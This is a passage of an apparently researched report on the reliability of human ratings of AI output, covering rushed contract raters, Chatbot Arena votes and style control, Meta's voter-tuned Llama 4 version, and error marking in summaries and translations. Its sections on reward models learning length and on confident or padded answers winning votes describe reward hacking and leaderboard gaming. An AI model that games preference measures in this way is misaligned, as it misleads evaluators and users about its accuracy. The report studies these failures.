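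Other accounts from 2023 describe similar time limits. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* summarises an Insider investigation that found limits of between 60 seconds and several minutes. Some raters told Insider that they guessed on technical questions, and one said a 60-second task needed three hours of research. Ed Stackhouse, who rated for Google through Appen, complained that raters could get two minutes for work that takes 15, according to Fortune (2023). That September, in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker*, Stackhouse (2023) said raters got two or three minutes for an answer that takes ten to verify. These estimates are rough, but in each of them a full check takes longer than the limit allows.

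Stackhouse wrote to Congress in May 2023, warning that the pace of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Appen later dismissed him and five colleagues, citing "business conditions". The Alphabet Workers Union, to which he belongs, dates the dismissals to 31 May. The six complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Appen was punishing them for organising, and they got their jobs back before the end of June.

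In September, eight members of Congress wrote to the heads of nine technology companies, including Google and OpenAI. Their letter asked whether each company had a process to ensure that raters' time per task was "sufficient from a product accuracy standpoint" (Office of Senator Markey, 2023).

### Errors that count as minor

Under the guidelines that Alba obtained, raters were to make sure that answers didn't contain inaccurate or misleading information, using their "current knowledge or quick web search". The instructions for rating helpfulness included the sentence "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

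One example was an answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" that dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines acknowledged the error but called it "minor in the context of answering the question".

That is a reasonable view of helpfulness, since a wrong film date will harm few people who ask who Michael Jackson was. But a rater has to find an error before deciding that it is minor. A rater who looked up the film and forgave the mistake would give the same score as one who never noticed it, so the score doesn't show whether the rater checked. The same guidelines discussed evidence that a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A wrong dose may also be a single wrong number in an otherwise good answer, and a rater can't tell from a quick reading that it matters more than the film date. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist,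 told Alba that even small errors were troubling because they could make chatbots appear to give correct details when they don't.

Google later stopped letting raters at GlobalLogic skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report from December 2024. Raters had previously been able to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new rule, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

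Google's engineers could discount those ratings if they read the notes, and might still learn something about how clear the answers were. If they use only the scores, they will treat a lay reader's impression of a medical or mathematical answer as a judgment of the whole answer.

### Google's replies

Google told Alba that it tests its AI products rigorously, and that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and are "by no means the only way we promote accuracy". It added that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating other qualities, such as tone or presentation.

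Google said it "is simply not the employer of any of these workers" and that its suppliers determine their pay, benefits, hours and tasks. Stackhouse had said that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Google also called the dismissals a matter between Appen and the workers, and said it respected the workers' right to join a union.

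The statement about direct impact leaves room for indirect effects. In RLHF, ratings affect the chatbot indirectly, through the reward model that developers train on them. Google may instead use ratings to compare versions of a model. This would resemble its use of search raters, who it has long said don't directly change rankings but can help it evaluate changes. In that case, missing an error wouldn't train the chatbot to repeat it, but could still lead Google to choose the less accurate version.

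The point about tone is plausible, and a short time limit would matter less for tasks that judge tone. But raters were also asked to look for inaccurate information. They told Alba that they had never heard directly from Google about the new work and didn't know where their feedback went. A rater who doesn't know this can't tell which tasks need a careful fact check.

### The estimated task time

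Many raters work to an "average estimated time", the employer's figure for how long a task should take. Managers can use it to judge a rater's speed, and some employers reportedly use it to calculate pay.

Suppose the wage is $15 an hour and each task is estimated to take three minutes, so each task is worth 75 cents. A rater who takes ten minutes to check an answer properly can finish six tasks in an hour. If pay follows the estimate, that rater earns $4.50 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The table shows hourly earnings under three pay rules.

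| Time taken | Paid for actual time | Paid for actual time, up to the estimate | Paid for the estimate, however long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | $15 | $15 | $30 |
| 3 minutes | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| 5 minutes | $15 | $9 | $9 |
| 10 minutes | $15 | $4.50 | $4.50 |

Both rules that use the estimate penalise slow work, but only the last one also rewards skimming.

Whether pay is based on the estimated time seems to depend on the employer. The best evidence is in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity. A worker at Telus, another of Google's suppliers, described having five minutes to check a video for rule violations, even though it might run for three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. A former worker for Outlier, an online platform for AI training work, said that some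 tasks expired after a maximum time, such as an hour, and the worker then got nothing.

Stackhouse earned $14.50 an hour. He said working too slowly could get him locked out of his account, which could mean days or weeks without paid work, but he didn't mention losing pay on individual tasks. Raters could hand back tasks that allowed too little time, but doing this too often could also get them locked out.

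Flat pay based on estimated completion time can underpay careful people even when the estimate is generous on average. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) examined three research surveys that paid every participant this way. About three quarters of the participants earned more than the intended hourly wage, and about a quarter earned less. Filling in a survey is very different from checking a chatbot's facts, but with flat pay, whoever takes longest at either task earns the least per hour.

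An estimate, like a time limit, does less harm if managers apply it to a rater's average time rather than to each task. But if an employer bases new estimates on how long raters have been taking, raters who skim will shorten the time everyone gets for the next batch.

Suppliers may also be under pressure. A worker for Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, recalled that the man in charge of all the rating projects for Google told workers their jobs depended on faster times, because the company hadn't yet secured the project. If that account is accurate, competition for Google's business helped set the workers' pace, even though the suppliers were their legal employers.

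### What 160 data workers reported

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents, not all of whom rated chatbots, named 28 employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their median wage was $15 an hour.

Of the respondents, 69% had to meet estimated times, and more than half of these (at least 35% of the whole sample, or about 55 people) said the estimates were often too short to complete the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. One Digitive worker on Google projects described being "like a factory worker for knowledge", fact-checking all day with five minutes per task.

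The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then advertised it on social media and through workers' networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to see it and to take the time to answer. The sponsors also have an interest in the result. The union organises Google's contract raters, and its president used the announcement, Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), to urge data workers to "join the fight". Some of the figures also don't add up. The report says that 86% of respondents worry about meeting their financial responsibilities, but it also says that 63% often do and 26% sometimes do, which totals 89%. The survey is good evidence that workers at many companies complain about time, but weak evidence of how common those complaints are in the industry.

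Neither the survey nor any of the press reports measures a detection rate, and raters who feel rushed may still catch most errors. Some employers have better data because they test their raters. A Telus worker described weekly quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that the company expected 97% accuracy. That figure isn't a detection rate, which an employer could calculate only by separately scoring raters on the test answers that contain errors.

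### Raters who hand the work to AI

A rater with too little time can also ask a chatbot to do the checking. In 2023, Fortune reported that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were using AI to label data. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, said in an interview quoted in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that raters who didn't know something were told to "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes". He said the employer didn't want them to spend an hour on their own research.

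The firms that supply raters to OpenAI forbid them to use AI for their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a September article for 404 Media, reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for doing so. OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom read real conversations with ChatGPT and rate and critique its answers. One contractor shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work, and told Cox, "I just needed a little boost." Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts ban using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

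Other contractors review the raters' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. The reviewers' instructions rule out AI-detection software as unreliable and forbid them to tell a rater what made them suspicious.

These signs make it much easier to catch a rater who pastes in a chatbot's comments than one who asks the chatbot which answer is better and then explains the choice in their own words. Speed is an especially unreliable sign because the industry presses raters to work fast, and one who skims may finish just as quickly as one who uses AI.

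Ratings don't necessarily become less accurate when raters hand the work to AI, since AI reviewers can catch errors that people miss, as they did in OpenAI's code-review study. But a model checking its own answer may repeat the mistake, and the rater may accept the result without question, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants did. The developer also loses the independent human judgment it paid for and doesn't know which ratings are affected.

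Some raters don't check at all. Another contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted it made much difference among hundreds of raters. Arithmetic partly supports this. If the other raters pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, and one rater in 20 picks at random, the overall rate falls only to 69%. If that one rater always picks the worse answer, it falls to 66.5%. But when a project collects only one rating per item, there are no other ratings to correct a bad one.

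### Paying for expertise

AI companies now advertise much higher pay for some of this work. Half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that they had earned slightly above the minimum wage. On 5 December 2026, the *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* page on the job board AITraining.jobs listed a median rate of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150. Those figures cover many kinds of AI training work, including coding, writing and rating.

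Pay varies widely even among specialists. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median advertised rates from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Workers may earn less than the advertised rate once they count unpaid tests and time spent waiting for tasks. Ordinary search raters in the United States averaged $19.93 an hour in June 2026, according to ZipRecruiter.

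Higher pay can attract people who need less time to check answers. A doctor may spot a wrong dose of lisinopril at once, while another rater would have to look it up. The doctor loses that advantage if the employer assigns questions about contract law. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had recruited experts in particular areas of biology, then gave them almost entirely the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

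## Public votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website for comparing chatbots that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in April 2023. It is now called Arena, and AI companies widely cite its rankings. Unlike Google's contract raters, who are paid and work under time pressure, visitors to the site can take as long as they like over a rating, but they are unpaid and nobody asks them to check anything.

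### How a vote works

A visitor types any question or request, sees answers from two AI models side by side, and can continue the conversation before voting. The site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among the site's voters, lists the four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.

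*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's first nine months, when about 90,000 people cast some 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Free access to more than 50 models attracted voters. The researchers asked people to compare answers instead of scoring them because they couldn't hold so many people to one grading standard and wanted voting to be easy.

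Visitors have a reason to check an answer only if they need it to be right. A programmer who plans to use the code will probably run it, but someone trying out the site with an invented question gains nothing by looking up the facts. People who ask because they don't know the answer will also have trouble noticing that it is wrong. Difficult questions may make errors even harder to notice, since evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* relied more on surface features as their tasks became denser.

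### From votes to ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each AI model has a strength, ξ, and the chance that a voter prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

A computer finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. This lets the site rank models against each other even if voters have never compared them directly. If A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. Reward models apply the same formula to single answers instead of whole models.

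The ratings use the chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that a voter will prefer the higher-rated model. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking with 1507 points, give or take 5, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The tenth model was at most 15 points behind, so voters would prefer the leader to it only about 52% of the time.

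Collecting more votes averages out random mistakes but not mistakes that most voters share. Suppose two models write equally appealing answers, but one makes a subtle error in 20% of them and the other in 10%. If voters noticed every error and otherwise chose at random, the more accurate model would win 55% of the time and lead by 35 rating points. If they noticed only one error in five, it would win 51% of the time and lead by 7 points. More votes would make the estimate of that 7-point lead more precise, but would not move it toward 35.

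Chatbot Arena's early method for finding abnormal users compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same models, so it wouldn't catch a voter who prefers polished answers if most other voters do too. In a small trial by Chiang and colleagues, the stricter version of the method caught 13 of 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users.

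### Agreement with fact-checkers

The site's founders defend the votes by noting that the prompts come from real users and cover a wide range of subjects. An automatic analysis sorted the prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total. They also argue that because new prompts arrive all the time, developers can't train a model on the test questions in advance, as they can with a fixed test.

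Chiang and colleagues also compared votes with expert judgments. They took battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two other models, Llama 2 13B, which is much weaker, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 160 battles against each. The experts were graduate students who didn't know which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. Voters agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed this gap mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

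High agreement was easy to reach because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles. The experts preferred it in 83% to 89% of cases. If those figures are accurate, someone who always chose GPT-4 Turbo without reading anything would have agreed with each expert more often than the voters did.

The comparison is better evidence for the ranking than for individual votes. Voters and experts both put GPT-4 Turbo well ahead of Llama 2, though voters understated its lead. Voters preferred it in 81% of battles, a lead of about 250 points on Arena's scale, while the experts' verdicts imply a lead of 330 to 370. But almost any sensible method would rank two such unequal models correctly, so the test doesn't show that voters can rank models only 15 points apart, especially if the models differ mainly in accuracy.

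### Adjusting for length and formatting

In 2024, some users wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, suspected that voters were responding to style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called style control, which adds the length of the answers and the number of headers, lists and bold passages to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes

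P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γZ)),

where Z is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), rescaled so that its effect can be compared with those of the other features. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The computer estimates the effect of length, γ, together with each model's adjusted strength, β. A model that wins only as often as the length of its answers predicts gets no credit for those wins.

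The fitted effect on votes was 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins 56% of the time. That advantage equals 43 rating points, far more than the spread among the top ten models in September 2026.

The table shows some ranks before and after the adjustment. Models can share a rank when their margins of error overlap.

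| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Style control can't separate useful length from padding, because the formula includes the number of words but not what they add. An answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step is longer and also more likely to be right, as LMSYS acknowledges. If voters reward the reasoning, γ rises just as it would if they rewarded padding, so the adjustment could penalise a model for giving useful explanations. Researchers studying SAT essays had the same difficulty.

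When LMSYS researchers left length out of the formula, the estimated effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. Similarly, some of the estimated effect of length may be due to thoroughness.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. The same limitation applies, because cheerful answers may also be better. An experiment could settle this by showing some voters an answer and others a padded version of it. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

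### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model. The launch announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". This version ranked second, but as Malik (2025) pointed out in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, Meta had optimised it for conversation and it wasn't the model the public could download.

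The site, by then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In these, the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers, often with emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced new rules (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defence that the old rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with different versions.

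The 30-place difference suggests that a developer can raise a model's rank considerably by tuning it for voters. It doesn't show that voters missed more errors in the experimental version, which may have been equally accurate but more pleasant to talk to. Testing this would require fact-checking both versions' answers to the same prompts.

### The site in 2026

LMSYS moved the site to its own address in September 2024 (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The team formed a company in 2025 (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*) and shortened the name to Arena in January 2026. When it announced the new name, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. Not every conversation leads to a vote, because people can also chat with a single model, which gives them nothing to compare.

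Arena now sells evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in companies whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts its income from these sales at $100 million a year. Outsiders can check some of Arena's work because, under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, the leaderboard lists only models that are generally available to the public, and the company publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data. Arena still maintains style-controlled ratings.

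Arena has added separate rankings for web development, images, video and AI agents, and other researchers have copied the format for specialised work. *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI models on data analysis, collects voters' reasons along with their votes and records how each analysis ran. Researchers can use these records to see whether voters preferred an analysis that had failed.

### Confident answers

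Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had five AI models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Another set of answers had no such instruction.

Paid crowd workers looked at two answers at a time and marked whether each contained any of seven kinds of error. For factual errors, the instructions told them to check Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

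| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error the crowd marked was real, its combined verdicts covered only about 9% of the wrong answers in the authoritative group, compared with at most 57% in the cautious group. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew what they hoped to find. The difference between the error rates they found in cautious and authoritative answers could be due to chance, but the gap between the crowd's 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% for authoritative answers is too large to explain that way. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowd marked.

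In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong question, and workers rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they weren't clicking at random. But checking facts takes longer than noticing that an answer is off topic. Workers earned 60 pence for each pair they checked for errors, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers.

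Workers who looked for errors before giving an overall score weighed those errors more heavily than workers who gave only a score. Arena's voters are more like the second group, since the site doesn't ask them to look for errors first. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* gives another reason to doubt overall verdicts. When people compared deliberately flawed answers, those with factual errors did better than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

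### What reward models learn about length

Developers can train reward models on preferences like these, and Wen and colleagues built one from Arena votes for an experiment described later. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They grouped answers by length and compared the reward model's scores before and after RLHF within each group. Any gain that disappeared within the groups came from longer answers.

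The preferences came from three datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of answers to general questions, Stack contains votes from a technical forum, and RLCD contains pairs of answers that an AI generated, with one meant to be better than the other. The last two columns show how often AI models acting as judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Preferences | Reward gain due to length | Wins after normal RLHF | Wins after training on length alone |
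|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 73% | 63% | 64% |

Training on length alone worked about as well as using a reward model. A preference for long answers among the judges doesn't fully explain this result. On WebGPT questions, the length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens (words or parts of words) and won 56% of the time. The longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model learned to add detail instead.

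The raters' preference for longer answers explains only part of the WebGPT result. They chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the training data so that length no longer predicted the raters' choices, the new reward model matched those choices 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than guessing. The reward model had learned little about what the raters valued besides length.

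These were small models by today's standards, and developers have since tried to correct for length. Arena added style control, and AlpacaEval, a test in which AI models judge chatbot answers, got a length-adjusted version in 2024. But replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance*, published in 2025, found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and following instructions.

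## Summaries and translations: overall scores against marked errors

Arena's voters and many paid raters give one verdict on a whole answer. They can do this without looking for errors, but a rater who has to mark each error must at least read the text. Researchers have asked raters to mark errors in summaries and translations, but they usually changed the raters and the time available as well, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

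### Summaries that copied

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used human ratings to train GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters working through the company Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions were to mark down summaries for including information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying.

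After 60,000 of these choices, the model copied about 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries straight from the source text. Copying kept the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 of each kind, 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries contained only claims that the source supported. For a version trained on human-written summaries instead, the counts were 8 and 19.

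But raters also preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. They even preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summaries, for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles. The researchers disagreed with these preferences. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that raters wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

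Raters can confirm a copied sentence by finding it in the source, but to check a paraphrase, they have to understand both versions. Copying is also better evidence of accuracy than length or a confident tone. But it doesn't show whether the summary covers the main points, which raters were also supposed to judge.

A later check weakened part of this explanation. In OpenAI's next summarisation project, more closely supervised raters also preferred the opening of a news article to the human summary. The researchers reviewed 143 of these comparisons and looked closely at the 20 where raters most strongly favoured the opening. In 13, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. So the raters' preference for copied news was at least partly sound. Copied openings of Reddit posts did poorly with the new raters, which suggests that the 2019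 raters had been too generous to them, though the researchers had also removed many of the worst human summaries of Reddit posts by then.

### Closer supervision

In 2019, OpenAI's researchers had little contact with the raters. They sent instructions and about 100 examples to Scale, which returned ratings within about half an hour, while the model was still training. By the time anyone identified a careless rater, the model might already have learned from that person's choices.

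*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a very different arrangement. New raters went through paid training, where they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room and discuss disagreements in video calls. The researchers collected ratings in large batches, monitored agreement and dismissed the weakest raters. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the project hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. Checking carefully therefore didn't reduce their earnings, though they had to meet a minimum speed to stay on after training.

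Raters now compared two summaries instead of four. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post.

Stiennon and colleagues report the total time only as "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 to 5,000 hours, each of the about 65,000 comparisons would have taken roughly two to five minutes.

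The table shows how often people agreed on the best Reddit summary. Agreement by chance is more likely with two options than with four, so the last two rows put agreement on a scale from 0% (chance) to 100% (perfect agreement).

| | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 25% | 50% |
| Raters with researchers | 38% | 77% |
| Researchers with each other | 61% | 73% |
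| Raters with researchers, adjusted | 17% | 54% |
| Researchers with each other, adjusted | 48% | 46% |

After the adjustment, the researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, so the task probably hadn't become much easier. The raters agreed with the researchers much more than before. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the text of the 2019 paper gives 46% (28% after adjustment) instead of 38%. The 77% also covers only one model's summaries and leaves out comparisons in which someone was undecided. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% for the whole training set.

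The training, pay, contact and task all changed at once, so the project can't show which of them mattered. Closer agreement with the researchers also doesn't prove that raters caught more errors, since they may instead have learned the researchers' tastes.

Like Google's helpfulness scores, a rater's overall choice between two summaries may not show whether the rater noticed an error. In one example, a woman wrote about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't mentioned. The other accurately said she was afraid of crying and offending her mother-in-law, but left out most of her worries. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The votes don't show whether those four missed the error or noticed it but cared more about coverage.

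Ziegler and colleagues had suggested asking raters to describe a summary's problems instead, as OpenAI later did with code. Two raters may disagree about which problem is worst but still agree that both problems are real.

### Marking each error in a translation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. In 2020, crowd workers scored Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 100 by comparing them with a human translation. They scored a second professional human translation below all eight of the machine systems that Google researchers later re-examined, perhaps partly because it was worded differently from the first.

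In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators judge the same material again using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The translators read each translation alongside the original and highlighted up to five errors in each segment, which was usually a sentence or two. They labelled each error by type, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and by severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning.

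Each error adds penalty points:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to pick out separate errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an English sentence, "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted," whose German translation turned the collards into cabbages and the chard into lard. Suppose one rater marks the lard as a major error and the cabbages as a minor one, for 6 points. Another marks both as major, for 10. A third misses the cabbages but marks the lard as major and also marks a minor comma error, for 5.1. The segment's score is the average, about 7.0. If the third rater had also missed the lard, the score would have been about 5.4, so a missed error makes a translation look better.

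Under MQM, the two human translations from Chinese came first and second, with average penalties of 3.4 and 3.6 points per segment. The best machine system averaged 5.0.

### Expert raters or a better question

This new ranking came from professionals who used a more detailed form and probably spent longer on each segment. To help separate the causes, Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a different group of professionals give each segment one overall score from 0 to 6. The table shows where some of the translations from Chinese ranked under each method. WMT ranked nine translations and the other methods ranked ten, because WMT used the first human translation as its guide.

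| Translation | WMT, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Comparing the two 0–6 columns nearly isolates the effect of expertise, because both groups answered the same question. Human B ranked seventh when crowd workers did the scoring and second when professionals did. The comparison isn't perfect, because three professionals rated each segment but only one crowd worker did, and the professionals may have taken more time.

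The last two columns compare professionals' overall scores with their marked errors, and the ranks are identical. Expertise therefore seems to explain most of the change in the ranking, and marking errors very little. The English-to-German results are similar. One of the translations was a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. The crowd ranked it fifth of ten and WMT's raters ranked it last, but professionals ranked it third under both methods.

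Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is still better at separating systems of similar quality. Their example is DiDi and a system from Tencent, which professionals scored only 0.04 points apart on the 0–6 scale. The MQM gap in their results table is 0.29, but MQM scores are also more spread out. As a share of the distance between the best and worst translations, the gap was 9% on the 0–6 scale and 12% under MQM, only a small improvement.

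The two methods' scores often disagreed on individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5. MQM may have been more accurate there, but Freitag and colleagues had no independent gold label to test this. Its clearer advantage is that it records what each rater found.

### Error span annotation

Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can cost up to about ten times as much per segment as an overall score, partly because trained experts can charge twice as much as other translators or bilingual speakers. They propose a cheaper method, error span annotation (ESA), in which raters highlight each error and label it major or minor but don't classify its type. Raters then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible.

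The overall score is kept because adding up marked errors can mislead. In one example, translation software rendered "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. The mistake affected two words, so the rater marked two spans, but still gave the sentence 70. Adding up errors also penalises length, since a text twice as long with the same error rate gets twice the penalty.

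Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English-to-German translations from 12 machine systems and one human translator. They used existing MQM ratings as the standard and compared all 78 possible pairs of translations. ESA and a new round of MQM each ranked 74 of the pairs in the same order as the standard. WMT's overall scores did worse. They also found ESA faster than MQM, and it didn't require MQM experts.

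The number of marked errors varied far more than the rankings did. The first group of ESA raters marked 0.45 errors per segment and a second group marked 1.00. The new MQM raters marked 0.53, while the original MQM raters had marked 3.37, more than six times as many, under much the same scheme. Kocmi and colleagues attributed this mainly to the raters themselves. If the original marks were mostly right, the new MQM raters missed most of the errors but still ranked the systems well, which can happen when raters miss about the same share of each system's errors. Missing that many errors would be a serious problem for a developer who wanted to correct them or train an AI to find them.

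WMT now uses both methods. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes WMT's 2025 contest for automatic raters, in which developers had to predict MQM and ESA scores. A separate task was to locate the errors. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on software for human evaluation, lists a forthcoming WMT report for 2026 titled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The title suggests that raters compared competing translations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) offers some support for this approach, citing a study in which professionals marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations of the same text together.

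### Annotators who mark different words

Even when annotators agree that a text is flawed, they often highlight different parts of it. Researchers usually measure the overlap with F1, which is twice the amount of text both people marked, divided by the sum of the amounts each marked. If two people mark ten words each and have three in common, F1 is 6/20, or 0.30.

In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), pairs of crowd workers marked errors in short AI-written descriptions of hotels. Their agreement, measured by F1, was 0.28 to 0.34 when any overlap counted as a match, and 0.11 to 0.20 when the type of error also had to match. Careless work probably caused much of the disagreement, since only 24% of the workers passed two attention checks, despite a bonus for passing. In-house experts reviewed a sample of 60 marks and found that slightly over half pointed to no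 real error. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a claim in the hotel's full description marked it as unsupported.

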